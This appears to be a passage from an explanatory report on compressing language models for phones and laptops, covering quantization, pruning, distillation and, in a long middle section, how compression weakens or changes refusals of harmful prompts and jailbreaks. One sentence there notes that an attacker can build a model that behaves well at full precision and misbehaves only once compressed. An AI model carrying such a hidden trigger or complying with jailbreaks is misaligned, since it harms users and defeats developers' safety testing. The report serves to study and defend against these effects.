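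Chen and colleagues argue that this shift has gone too far. With groups of 32, 8-bit integers are more accurate than 8-bit floating-point numbers as long as the largest value in a group is less than about 7.5 times the typical one, which it nearly always is. They also estimate that the integer circuits use 37% less energy. At 4 bits, integers are more accurate only when this ratio is below about 2, and real groups exceed that. Developers can lower the ratio by first "rotating" the numbers, which mixes them so that an outlier is spread over its neighbours, and the effect cancels out in the multiplication. After rotation, 4-bit integers in groups of 16 were more accurate than Nvidia's 4-bit floating-point format. Phone makers could therefore use 4-bit activations on NPUs that have only integer circuits.

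### Rounding after training, or training with rounding

The quantization method that needs the least compute is rounding a model's weights after training. Plain rounding moves each weight to the nearest value the lower-precision format allows. GPTQ, a widely used improvement, runs some sample text through the network, then rounds the weights in small blocks, adjusting the remaining weights to offset the rounding error. According to Maskey and colleagues, such methods stay competitive down to about 4 bits and deteriorate quickly below that.

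Quantization-aware training simulates the rounding while the network trains. The software keeps a full-precision copy of each weight but computes the network's output with the rounded version. Suppose the copy is 0.34 and the network uses 0.3. If a larger weight would improve the output, a training step may move the copy to 0.36, and the network then uses 0.4. A tiny change in the copy usually leaves the rounded weight unchanged, so rounding gives the training algorithm no slope to follow. The software therefore ignores the rounding when calculating which way to move each copy. Over many steps, training finds rounded weights that work well together, which rounding one weight at a time cannot do.

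Two papers from October 2026 compare these methods at 2 bits per weight. *Few Bits, One Law* tested a Llama 3 model with 3 billion weights on eight multiple-choice tests, and *Right On Q* tested Qwen3 1.7B on maths, coding, knowledge and instruction-following.

| Average score (%) | 16-bit weights | 2-bit, GPTQ | 2-bit, best training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B, multiple choice | 65.1 | 38.0 | 63.0 |
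| Qwen3 1.7B, nine mixed tests | 67.6 | 2.5 | 45.2 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, competition maths only | 41.9 | 0.0 | 10.4 |

Random guessing would score about 35% on the eight multiple-choice tests, so GPTQ at 2 bits left the Llama model barely better than chance. Quantization-aware training recovered nearly all of the loss on those tests, but the Qwen model still lost a third of its average score and three quarters of its score in competition maths. The Qwen model is smaller, which may explain part of the difference, but the kind of test probably explains more. To get a multiple-choice question right, a model only has to give the correct answer a slightly higher probability than the alternatives, whereas one wrong step can ruin a long solution. A claim that 2-bit models lose "almost nothing" may therefore be true for multiple-choice tests but badly wrong for tests that require long solutions.

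Scores fell much less at 3 bits than at 2. The best training method in *Right On Q* kept 60.8 of the 67.6 points at 3 bits, and 32.6 of the 41.9 in competition maths. The choice of rounding method also mattered more at 3 bits. GPTQ scored 16.1, while AutoRound, which also works on a finished model, scored 52.0. At 2 bits, AutoRound scored only 11.8.

Quantization-aware training needs the developer's data and a good deal of computing. *ParetoQ*, a Meta study by Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), divided a fixed training budget between ordinary and quantization-aware training for a model with 125 million weights. Accuracy was highest with about 90% ordinary training followed by 10% quantization-aware training. Models at 3 or 4 bits stopped improving after about 10 billion tokens of quantization-aware training, and models at 2 bits or fewer after about 30 billion. The weights also changed more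 at 2 bits or fewer, by around 40% on average, compared with 10–20% at 3 or 4 bits. Liu and colleagues suggest that the training repairs the original network at 3 bits and above but builds partly new internal representations below that.

### Ternary weights

A ternary weight is −1, 0 or 1, multiplied by a scale that many weights share. Storing one of three values takes about 1.58 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 3), so developers often call models with these weights "1.58-bit". A neuron can add or subtract its activations and multiply only the total by the scale. With activations of 0.5 and 2.0 and weights of 1 and −1, for example, it computes 0.5 − 2.0 before applying the scale. A chip designed for ternary networks could therefore leave out most of the multipliers.

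Phones and laptops already have multipliers, so ternary weights help them by reducing the data read from memory. *VibeVoice-ASR-BitNet Technical Report* (2026) describes a speech recogniser whose language component has 1.5 billion ternary weights. The software stores each weight in 2 bits, expands it to an 8-bit integer on the processor and multiplies as usual. This saves no arithmetic compared with 8-bit weights, but the processor reads an eighth as much weight data per token as it would with 16-bit weights. Training failed to converge when the developers switched the rounding on all at once, so they blended it in gradually.

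Storing a ternary weight in 2 bits wastes some space, because 2 bits can hold four values. Five ternary weights have 243 combinations, so they fit in one 8-bit byte, at 1.6 bits each, but unpacking them takes extra work. Liu and colleagues prefer plain 2-bit weights for similar reasons. They found that ternary, 2-bit and 3-bit models of the same size in memory were about equally accurate, and 2 bits suit the hardware best.

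The parts of a network that stay at high precision can also take up much of the space. *How Weight Encoding Affects Language Model Placement and Performance* (2026) tested small models on Apple's NPU, including one with 28 million weights that takes up 55.9 megabytes at 16 bits. Making 92% of its weights ternary reduced it to 10.7 megabytes. The other 8% stayed at 16 bits and take up about 40% of that space. The share is usually smaller in larger models. PrismML's 27-billion-weight model takes up 3.9 gigabytes, an average of less than 1.2 bits per weight.

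### Removing weights

Pruning usually starts with the weights that affect the output least, such as those closest to zero. Removing them one by one, wherever they are, reduces accuracy the least per weight removed, according to the survey *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025). This leaves zeros scattered through the weight table.

Ordinary chips gain little from scattered zeros because a grid of multipliers takes as long to multiply by zero as by any other number. To skip the zeros, the software must store only the remaining weights and their positions. If half the weights in a 4-bit model are zero and each remaining weight needs a 16-bit position, storage averages (4 + 16) ÷ 2 = 10 bits per original weight, two and a half times as much as leaving the zeros in. Using one bit per weight to mark whether it is zero lowers the average to 1 + 4 ÷ 2 = 3 bits, but this saves only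 a quarter of the original memory, and the chip has to work out where each weight belongs. *Unified Static-Dynamic Pruning for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) explains that language models usually tolerate only a moderate share of zeros, and that the overhead of storing positions and reading memory irregularly often outweighs the saved arithmetic.

Specialised software can run a model faster when most of its weights have been removed. *Leave it to the Specialist* (2025) ran Llama 2 7B with DeepSparse, a program written to run such models on ordinary processors. The model ran up to 2.5 times as fast with 70% of its weights removed, and about four times as fast with 90% removed.

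Some chips have circuits for a pattern called 2:4, in which two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. Two bits are enough to record each remaining weight's position in its group, and the chip can skip half of the multiplications on a fixed schedule. *SpenseGPT* (2026) lists Nvidia, AMD and Meta among the makers of such chips. To fit the pattern, developers must remove exactly half of the weights, even in layers that need more of them, so accuracy drops noticeably unless they retrain the model at length.

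Removing whole neurons works on any chip because it leaves a smaller network without gaps. *LILA* (2026) removed 25% of Llama 2 7B this way and raised its speed on an Nvidia A100 from 25.6 to 34.0 tokens per second. This 1.33-fold gain matches the bandwidth ceiling for a model three quarters the size. *Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) removed half of the first-generation Llama 7B and made it 2.2 times as fast on a desktop gaming card. However, removing whole neurons reduces accuracy because it also removes their useful weights.

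Apple's 20-billion-weight phone model uses a temporary form of pruning, loading only some of its weights from flash. A small part of the network processes the prompt and selects which groups of weights to load. Many server models select different weights for every token, but flash is too slow for that, so Apple's model selects once per prompt and occasionally revises the selection as it generates text.

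### Training a small model to imitate a large one

In ordinary training, a language model adjusts its weights to make the actual next word in a text more likely. In distillation, it also learns from the probabilities that a larger "teacher" model gives to every possible next word. After "The capital of Australia is", for example, a teacher might give Canberra 90%, Sydney 7% and Melbourne 2%. Each training example then carries more information than the text alone, because the probabilities also show which wrong answers are plausible.

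Distillation produces an ordinary small network, so it needs no special support from the device. The extra work happens in the data centre, where the developer must train or obtain a teacher and run it over the training text. Apple (2025) cut the cost of training the teacher for its 3-billion-weight phone model by 90% by expanding an existing 3-billion-weight model instead of training a large one from scratch. Apple had a bigger teacher available for its 2026 generation. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices*, a news article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Apple distilled the new models from Google's Gemini models.

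### What Apple and Google publish

Apple's 2025 phone model is the best-documented commercial example of very low precision. Most of its 3 billion weights have 2 bits each, and Apple applied the rounding during training. The embedding table, which turns words into numbers, has 4-bit weights, and the KV cache has 8-bit values. Apple then trained small extra sets of weights, called adapters, to recover some of the lost quality. It reports that compression lowered the model's score on MGSM, a test of school maths in several languages, by about 4.6%, and raised its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, by 1.5%. As in the results above, compression harmed maths more than multiple choice, but the losses are much smaller than in *Right On Q*. MGSM is also far easier than competition maths.

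Apple's graphics processors contain hardware that unpacks compressed images for games. Apple compressed the weights of its finished 2025 server model in the same image format, at 3.56 bits per weight, so this hardware can unpack them without extra computation. The model's scores fell by 2.7% on MGSM and 2.3% on MMLU.

The table combines Google's size figures for Gemma 3 (2025), which Willison (2025) quotes in *Gemma 3 QAT Models*, with those Google gives for Gemma 4 (2026). The Gemma 4 figures include a 20% allowance for other data that the software loads.

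| Model | 16-bit (GB) | 8-bit (GB) | 4-bit (GB) | Phone format (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 2 | – | 0.5 | – |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8 | – | 2.6 | – |
| Gemma 3 27B | 54 | – | 14.1 | – |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 11.4 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 17.9 | 8.9 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 26.7 | 13.4 | 6.7 | – |

Gemma 4 E2B is large for a model with 2 billion "effective" weights because it also has big lookup tables, which use memory but little computing. Its phone format uses 2 bits per weight for some of the layers that generate tokens and higher precision for others. Quantization can't account for the whole reduction in memory, since the model would still take up 1.4 GB if every weight were stored at 2 bits. Part of the reduction probably comes from keeping the lookup tables out of working memory, as Google does in a text-only version that needs 0.84 GB.

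Google chose by hand which layers to compress most, but this can also be learned during training. *Variable Bit-width Quantization* (2026) trained a model and learned the precision for each group of weights at the same time. The first block of layers ended up at 4 bits and the other blocks at 2 bits, and the overall average was about 1.8 bits.

Both companies say less about accuracy for their 2026 models. Google says its quantization-aware training gives better quality than rounding after training, but its announcement includes no scores. Apple says it compressed its models "substantially while maintaining high accuracy", but doesn't give the number of bits or the loss in accuracy. Apple's published comparisons are between the new models and last year's, so they don't show how much accuracy was lost to compression.

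### More weights, or more bits for each?

A phone with 4 GB to spare could hold a model with 2 billion weights at 16 bits, 8 billion at 4 bits or 16 billion at 2 bits. Maskey and colleagues tested this choice directly by training three models, each with about 7.8 GB of weights. All three had the same training recipe, except that the two compressed models also had rounding during training.

| | 4 billion weights, 16-bit | 12 billion, 4-bit | 31 billion, 1-bit |
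|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (MMLU) | 33.2 | 50.9 | 51.6 |
| Coding (HumanEval Instruct) | 26.2 | 36.0 | 42.7 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 27.9 | 48.5 | 45.3 |
| Tokens per second, one user | 88.8 | 79.3 | 60.7 |

Both compressed models scored higher than the 16-bit model on all twelve tests. Most of the gain came from the step from 16 bits to 4. The 1-bit model scored higher than the 4-bit model on most tests, often narrowly, but lower in maths.

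The models in this comparison use the same amount of memory but different amounts of computing. The 31-billion-weight model needs about eight times as much arithmetic per token as the smallest one, so a phone would take roughly eight times as long to read a prompt. Training it also took roughly eight times as much computing. The baseline model trained on only 150 billion tokens, about a hundredth of the 14 trillion that Apple used for its 2025 server model. Models trained on more tokens may need more bits per weight, in which case the advantage of 1-bit models would shrink.

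Liu and colleagues found a different ranking with models of up to 3 billion weights. Ternary, 2-bit and 3-bit models were generally more accurate than 4-bit models of the same size in memory, but 1-bit models were clearly worse. The two studies rounded weights differently. Maskey and colleagues found that 1-bit training is unstable with the usual evenly spaced grid, so they placed the grid points where the weights cluster.

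For maths, the best precision may be much higher. *Not All Bits Are Equal* (Kim, Ewer and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights in 1,700 configurations. In competition maths, the 8-billion-weight model at 8 bits (8.9 GB) consistently did better than the 14-billion-weight model at 4 bits (9.3 GB). On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, 4 bits were generally the best use of memory. Kim and colleagues suggest that knowledge depends mainly on the number of weights, while calculation depends on their precision. However, they quantized the models with GPTQ, and quantization-aware training might have narrowed the gap in maths.

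Kim and colleagues also counted the KV cache, which grows with the length of the answer and is often left out of other comparisons. They found that when the weights take up less than about 4.2 GB, as they must on most phones, extra memory helps more when used for a larger model than for a longer answer. For example, the 4-billion-weight model at 4 bits with 10,000 tokens of reasoning did better than the 1.7-billion-weight model at 8 bits with 18,000.

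Models stored at 4 bits per weight seem to lose little accuracy in practical work. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) tested local models on data-processing jobs done with software tools. A 9-billion-weight model completed 80.0% of them at 4 bits and 81.3% at 16 bits. The 4-bit version took up about 6.5 GB and was smaller, faster and more accurate than a 4-billion-weight model at 16 bits. For most uses, the larger model at 4 bits is the better choice. Going below 4 bits can be worthwhile if the developer trains the model with rounding, but the evidence is mixed, and for hard maths it suggests staying at 4 bits or above.

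### A chip that leaves little choice

Some chips largely determine the precision a model uses. *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (Abreu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) adapts a language model with 370 million weights to Loihi 2, a neuromorphic research chip. Most of the model's weights are ternary, and about 35% of those are zero. Loihi 2 can skip the zeros, which saves energy but not memory, because a list of the nonzero weights would take up about 7.5 times as much space as the full table.

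The model had to run in fixed-point arithmetic, which stores every number as an integer, with a fixed number of its binary digits counted as coming after the point. Loihi 2 allows at most 8 bits for a weight and 24 for an activation. Abreu and colleagues also restricted all scaling factors to powers of two, so the chip could rescale a number by shifting its bits instead of multiplying.

The difficulty arose in normalization, a step that keeps activations at a steady size by dividing them by the square root of the sum of their squares. The model adds 0.000001 to that sum to avoid dividing by zero. With 12 binary digits after the point, the smallest step is 1/4,096, or about 0.00024, so the constant rounded to zero. Abreu and colleagues raised it to 0.001, about four steps. They then simulated the changes on a GPU and measured the average score on six multiple-choice tests, where the original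 model scored 39.6.

| | Constant 0.000001 | Constant 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit activations | 38.5 (−2.9%) | 35.4 (−10.7%) |
| 16-bit activations | 39.6 (0.0%) | 39.8 (+0.4%) |

Guessing would score about 33 on these tests, so the 10.7% fall erased roughly two thirds of the model's margin over chance. Neither change did much damage alone. The larger constant was harmless with 16-bit activations, and 8-bit activations lowered the score by only 2.9% with the original constant. A developer who tested the two changes separately would have missed the problem. Abreu and colleagues chose 16-bit activations for the chip, twice the precision that many phone NPUs use.

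## Does a compressed model still behave like the original?

Developers usually judge a compressed model by its average score, but two models with the same score can give different answers. These differences matter most for safety, because developers often test the full-precision model and then ship a compressed copy. In the best-controlled tests, storing weights in 8 bits hardly changed how often a model refused harmful requests. Some 4-bit copies refused much less often than the original, others refused more often, and the usual quality checks often missed the change.

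### Equal scores, different answers

Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 test questions correctly. After compression it gets 6 of those 70 wrong, but it gets 6 of the other 30 right. The score is still 70, although 12 answers have switched between right and wrong. The flip rate is the share of questions on which this happens:

flip rate = (right answers lost + right answers gained) ÷ number of questions

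The flip rate here is 12%. The score depends only on the difference between losses and gains, which is zero.

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues introduced this measure for compressed language models in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024). They tested six quantization schemes on seven sets of questions. Accuracy stayed within 2 percentage points of the 16-bit original, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Their count leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another. Including those changes would make it 1.2 to 1.4 times as high on multiple-choice tests.

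Rounding creates almost as many right answers as it destroys. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the margin, the gap in probability between the model's top two options. For Llama 2 70B on MMLU, the margin averaged 0.76 when the model was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. Small errors in the weights mostly change answers with a small margin, and those are more often wrong to begin with. One 4-bit scheme changed 5.0% of this model's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

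In a test of 1,000 questions where the original model gets 600 right, those rates mean that the compressed model gets 30 of those 600 wrong and changes 53 of the 400 wrong answers. With four options, a third of those 53 changes, or about 18, would be correct by chance, and the real share is somewhat higher. The score therefore falls by at most about 12 questions, although at least 48 answers have switched between right and wrong.

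A language model writes text by choosing one token at a time, and one changed token can change the rest of the reply. Almeida Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared 19 models with 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies and counted how often the most likely next token changed. The best predictor of these changes was total variation, which is half the sum of the differences between two sets of probabilities. If the original gives three possible tokens 50%, 40% and 10%, and the copy gives them 45%, 46% and 9%, the total variation is (5 + 6 + 1) ÷ 2 = 6%. Averaged over a text, total variation was close to the share of tokens that changed, with a median ratio of 1.05. Compression papers more often report another measure, KL divergence. When Almeida Felicio compared compression methods across different models and texts, the method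 that changed more tokens had the better KL divergence in 11% of cases, but the better total variation in only 1%.

Some flips have nothing to do with compression. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, point out that an unchanged model can therefore answer the same request differently on different hardware, or even when the request is batched with different ones. Developers can't tell much from a flip rate until they know how many flips such harmless changes cause.

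### Refusals on 100 harmful prompts

The same method works for safety if the two outcomes are "refuses" and "complies" instead of "right" and "wrong". In *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 100 harmful prompts to six chat models, first at 16 bits and then after four kinds of compression. They rounded the weights to 8 or 4 bits, or pruned the 10% or 20% of weights closest to zero, without retraining. Each model always chose its most likely next token and generated at most 64 tokens.

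The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the outcome changed. The number in brackets is safety erosion, Li and colleagues' term for the rate at which the compressed model complied with prompts that the original had refused.

| Model | 8-bit | 4-bit | 10% pruned | 20% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 12 (2) | 21 (5) | 20 (9) | 24 (14) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2 (1) | 5 (4) | 3 (0) | 6 (2) |
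| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | 12 (8) | 22 (10) | 18 (9) | 22 (10) |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4 (1) | 8 (4) | 4 (2) | 9 (7) |
| Mistral-7B | 8 (6) | 18 (9) | 14 (7) | 12 (7) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 (1) | 6 (2) | 4 (1) | 11 (4) |

Li and colleagues' figures support a weaker claim than their conclusion that compression "systematically degrades guardrails". They report safety erosion, the rate at which a compressed model switches from refusing harmful prompts to complying, but don't say what it is a percentage of. All the figures are whole numbers, which suggests that this rate and the rate of switches to refusing are both out of 100 prompts. In that case, the 4-bit Llama-3.2-1B switched to complying on 5 prompts and to refusing on 16, so it refused 11 more harmful prompts than the original did. At 4 bits, Qwen and Mistral switched equally often in both directions, and only Gemma complied more overall, by 3 prompts.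 If safety erosion is instead a percentage of the prompts that the original refused, even fewer of the switches were to complying.

Those flips still matter to a developer who checked the original's refusals one by one, because the compressed Phi-3.5-mini complies with 10 requests that the original refused. They do not show that the model became more harmful on average.

The method for recognising refusals adds further doubt. A program counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I cannot", "sorry", "illegal" or "dangerous". A reply that begins "This is illegal, but here is how to do it" would therefore count as a refusal, and "I won't help with that" would count as complying. If compression changes how a model words its replies, the program can record a switch between refusing and complying even when the substance is the same.

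### Are small models more fragile?

Li and colleagues also conclude that models with under 4 billion weights are more fragile than those with 7 or 8 billion. The two Llama models fit this, with flip rates at 4 bits of 21% for the smaller and 6% for the larger, a gap too large to be chance. But Gemma-2-2B changed least of all six models at 4 bits, and Mistral-7B changed almost as often as the 1-billion-weight Llama.

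The safety erosion figures are based on only 100 prompts, which makes them too imprecise to settle the question. If a model switches to complying on 5 of 100 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate is about 2% to 11%. The small Llama's 5% and the large one's 2% could easily reflect the same underlying rate.

Other studies give the claim some support. Dutta and colleagues found fewer answer flips in larger models, although 3–8% of Llama 2 70B's answers still flipped at 4 bits. In *MOMAT*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured how often harmful instructions succeeded against Llama 2 before and after compression to 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations. On two sets of instructions, the rate rose by 4.4 and 3.0 percentage points for the 7-billion-weight model and fell by 0.7 and 2.0 points for the 13-billion-weight one. These changes are small and come from one family of models.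 Size probably helps, but a developer can't use it to predict how a particular model will behave.

### Does compression make models refuse less?

In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) examined 51 combinations of model and number format, using six models with up to about 7 billion weights. In nine of them, text quality stayed within 2 points of the original or improved, while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. Seven of the nine used GPTQ or AWQ, methods that use sample text to decide how to round the weights, and the worst case was a GPTQ version of Llama-3.2-1B. Q4_K_M, a common 4-bit format for the local-inference program llama.cpp, never changed the refusal rate by more than 3 points, as counted by an AI judge.

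Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested whether results like these arise because any disturbance of the weights damages refusal. The study used three models with 3 to 4 billion weights, and most of the tests were fixed in advance. The 8-bit copies changed the refuse-or-comply label on 3–10% of prompts, but the changes cancelled out, so the overall refusal rate stayed the same.

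At 4 bits, two of the three models changed in opposite directions:

- Qwen2.5-3B became easier to push into harmful replies. Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant answer and let the model continue. According to an AI judge, the share of harmful continuations rose from 18.0% to 24.2%. Human labels gave a larger rise of 19 points, with a wide margin of error.
- Llama-3.2-3B became more cautious. On 400 jailbreaks (prompts worded to get around a model's refusals), it complied 34.8% of the time, down from 45.0%. It also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it had not become better at recognising harm.
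- Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either test.

Kaya then altered the original weights by the same amount as 4-bit rounding does, but in other patterns. When the errors were shuffled or random, the changes in behaviour averaged close to zero. Reversing the sign of every real rounding error tended to reverse the change in behaviour, and doubling the errors made the change larger. So the pattern of errors mattered more than their size. The pattern differs between rounding methods, which may be why studies of the same model disagree. Kadadekar found that AWQ cut Llama-3.2-3B's refusals by 23 points, but Kaya, using different software and prompts, found no significant change with AWQ.

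Ordinary quality checks don't reliably detect these changes. When Kaya applied only half of the rounding error to Llama-3.2-3B, the probabilities the model gave to ordinary text barely changed, but its compliance with jailbreaks fell by 5.8 points. Q4_K_M did not change the behaviour of either model Kaya tried it on, which is consistent with Kadadekar's result. It looks like the safer choice at 4 bits, although one of the six Q4_K_M copies still failed Kadadekar's wider checks.

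### What Q-resafe found

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compressed Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct to 8 and 4 bits using four methods, and reported in *Q-resafe* that every method made the models less safe. They measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful instructions that produced a harmful reply. Before compression, the rate was 0.3% for Llama and 9.2% for Gemma.

Three of the methods also train the model further on example conversations. AQLM fine-tunes after rounding, LLM-QAT uses quantization-aware training, and QLoRA trains a small set of extra weights on top of a compressed model. The table shows attack success rates for Llama. For the last column, the training examples included ten harmful instructions with harmful answers.

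| Method | 8-bit | 4-bit | 2-bit | 4-bit, harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQLM | 17.1% | 18.5% | 40.1% | 77.4% |
| LLM-QAT | 15.1% | 16.9% | 36.9% | 71.2% |
| QLoRA | 41.7% | 42.3% | 82.0% | 85.3% |

The extra training probably caused much of this damage. Going from 8 bits to 4 makes the rounding far coarser, yet it added less than 2 points. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared retraining models on new data with retraining them on their own output, which keeps the mechanics of fine-tuning but adds little new content. Safety fell much less when the models were retrained on their own output. At 2 bits, however, the rounding seems to do serious harm.

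With the fourth method, AWQ, 4-bit Llama's rate was 4.5 to 17.3 points higher than the original's when both used the same sampling settings, which control how randomly a model picks its next token. This is a substantial loss, and fine-tuning can't explain it because AWQ only rounds. Chen and colleagues give 42.4% for the 4-bit Llama, but this isn't comparable with the original's 0.3%, because they measured the 42.4% with altered sampling settings. Under such settings, the uncompressed Llama already scored 18–30%.

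### Repairing refusals, or restoring them while compressing

Q-resafe is also the name of a method for repairing the compressed model. The developer gives the same prompts to the original and compressed models and treats the original's reply as the better one in each pair. Training then makes the compressed model more likely to produce replies like the original's. To limit side effects, the method updates only the weights that most influence those replies, and periodically reselects them as the model changes.

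Updating 60% of the 4-bit Llama's weights cut the attack success rate to 1.8% in 1.2 hours on a GPU. Updating all of them cut it to 1.6% in 2.1 hours, and updating only 20% left it at 13.9%. Ordinary training on such pairs of replies worked about as well but took three to eight times as long, so selecting which weights to update mainly saves time. The repaired 2-bit model still had an attack success rate of 12.4%.

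For AWQ, Chen and colleagues repaired the model differently, by keeping the most safety-relevant weights at 16 bits, which reduces the memory saved by compression. If 60% of the weights stayed at 16 bits and the rest were stored at 4, the average would be 11.2 bits per weight.

*Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses the compression step to restore safety that a model lost during fine-tuning. Companies often fine-tune a chat model for their own task, and a few harmful examples in the data can stop it from refusing harmful requests. In the paper's main experiment, Llama-2-7B-Chat had a harmful score of 40.38 after fine-tuning on data that was 5% harmful, compared with 3.07 without the harmful examples.

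In the original model, harmful and harmless prompts produce clearly different activations, and fine-tuning blurs that difference. Tan and colleagues fit a simple dividing line between the two groups at each layer of the original. They then compress the fine-tuned model to 8-bit weights and activations, adjusting the rounding scales and clipping limits to keep activations from harmless prompts close to their old values and to move those from harmful prompts further onto the harmful side of the line.

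This lowered the harmful score from 40.38 to 7.88, while accuracy on the task fell from 47.97% to 47.23%. With 10% harmful data, the score fell from 67.11 to 4.02 for Gemma 2 9B and from 60.38 to 5.78 for Qwen2.5-7B, and accuracy fell by 1.5 to 2.3 points. The process took about 40 minutes on a desktop gaming card for a model with 7 billion weights. The benefit comes from the added aim, not from rounding itself. Task accuracy doesn't measure whether the model now refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous, so a developer would have to test that separately.

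Someone with bad intentions can exploit compression too, by preparing a model that behaves well at full precision and misbehaves only once compressed.

### Long reasoning, tools, confidence and languages

Low precision harms long calculations more than multiple-choice answers, as described in an earlier section. In *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, with 1.5 to 70 billion weights. They found almost no loss of accuracy with 8-bit weights and activations, or with 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations, but a considerable risk of loss at lower precision. The compressed models did not write longer answers.

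*Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer, but They Do Not* (2026) found that aggressive compression did make the reasoning longer, and that it also lowered accuracy. In up to 52% of the failures, the model had reached the right answer partway through but did not give it as the final answer. Making words such as "but" and "wait" less likely shortened the reasoning by 12–23% without lowering accuracy. On a phone, shorter reasoning would save battery and memory.

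For models that use tools, the loss from compression seems to depend on how many steps a task has. *Can Compressed LLMs Truly Act?* (Dong, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 12 kinds of task. Rounding to 4 bits lowered performance by only 1–3% on planning a workflow or calling a tool, but by 10–15% on longer tasks such as text games and simulated science experiments. Small losses add up over many steps. If compression adds a 1% chance of a fatal mistake at each step, a 20-step task fails about 18% more often. But the loss on long tasks is not always this large. In the data-processing jobs described earlier, a model with 9 billion weights lost only 1.3 points at 4 bits.

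Evidence on confidence is weaker. A well-calibrated model is right on, for example, 80% of the answers to which it gives an 80% probability. Hybrid schemes that forward hard questions to a server depend on good calibration. Dong and colleagues found that compressed models were overconfident about some of the first tokens in a reply and underconfident about others, and that the difference faded later in the reply. In the 100-prompt test by Li and colleagues, uncertainty about the first token rose in four of the six models at 4 bits and fell in the other two. Neither result shows whether confidence still matches accuracy. Kadadekar tested whether changes in calibration could identify the copies that had stopped refusing and found almost no connection.

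Most of this research uses English prompts, but *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) also includes harmful instructions in Korean and Arabic. There is reason to expect more flips in languages a model knows less well. Dutta and colleagues found that harder tests produce more flips because the margins are smaller, and small models already did much worse in Kiswahili than in English. This is still a prediction, and a developer would have to measure flips in each language a product supports.

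### Testing the version that ships

To know how the shipped model behaves, a developer has to test the exact file users will run, with the same software, chat template and sampling settings. The settings alone can matter more than compression, as when they raised the uncompressed Llama's result from 0.3% to as much as 30%. The test also has to run on the target devices, because the same file can give different results on different chips.

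The developer should give the original and the shipped version the same prompts and compare each pair of answers. Kübler and colleagues recommend a version of McNemar's test, which ignores every prompt on which the two models agree. If compression did no harm, each flip is equally likely to be a loss or a gain. In the example at the start of this section, the 6 losses and 6 gains are what we would expect by chance. A split of 10 losses to 2 gains would occur by chance only about 2% of the time, so it would be good evidence of damage. For Llama-3.2-3B, Kaya found 54 prompts on which only the original complied and 13 on which only the 4-bit copy did. The probability of that split arising by chance is less than one in a million.

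The number of prompts determines how small a change the test can detect. Under Kübler and colleagues' formula, an 80% chance of detecting a real loss requires roughly

number of prompts = 6.2 × flip rate ÷ (loss)²

With a flip rate of 10%, detecting a 5-point loss takes about 250 prompts, and detecting a 1-point loss takes about 6,200. With 100 prompts and a flip rate of 20%, as for some of the models in Li and colleagues' table, the test can reliably detect only a net change of about 11 points or more. Developers can reduce the work by dropping prompts that are unlikely to flip. Kübler and colleagues cut one large benchmark almost in half this way and kept most of the flips.

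The developer also needs a baseline for flips that compression did not cause. Kaya used an 8-bit copy for this. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes another approach, which counts only the flips beyond those seen after restarting the program, switching inference software or changing the batch.

A person or an AI judge must then decide which replies count as harmful. Kaya's AI judge found harm in 21% of Qwen2.5-3B's replies, while a human reader found it in 38%. Many replies had hit the 128-token limit just as the model was starting to comply. The limit should therefore be high enough for replies to finish, and people should check a sample of the AI judge's decisions. The prompts should also include harmless requests that sound harmful, because otherwise a model that refuses everything would look perfectly safe.

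Li and colleagues suggest repeating such tests after every compression step, then accepting, adjusting or undoing that step. To reduce the work, Kadadekar built a first check for changes in the opening words of a model's refusals. It flagged all ten of the most worrying copies and gave lower priority to about two thirds of the rest, but Kadadekar tuned it on the same copies, so it may do worse on new ones.

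The developer of an open-weight model often can't run these tests on the copies people use. Anyone can make a 4-bit copy with a single command and publish it, and each copy has its own rounding errors. Only the person who publishes a copy can compare it with the original before others download it.

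## How do neuromorphic chips differ from ordinary ones?

Neuromorphic chips try to avoid the constant movement of weights that slows language models on phones and laptops. The word "neuromorphic" covers three design ideas, and a chip can use one without the others:

- **Memory beside computation.** The chip consists of many small cores, each with its own memory for the weights it uses.
- **Work triggered by events.** A core computes when a message arrives and is otherwise mostly idle.
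- **Communication by spikes.** A neuron sends a one-bit pulse instead of a number, so the message conveys only that the neuron fired, and when.

IBM's NorthPole puts memory beside computation but doesn't use events or spikes, so a good result from it is not evidence that spikes help. BrainChip's Akida puts memory beside computation and works on events, but its cores can send each other ordinary numbers instead of spikes. SynSense's Speck combines memory beside computation, events and spikes.

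### A spiking neuron in five time steps

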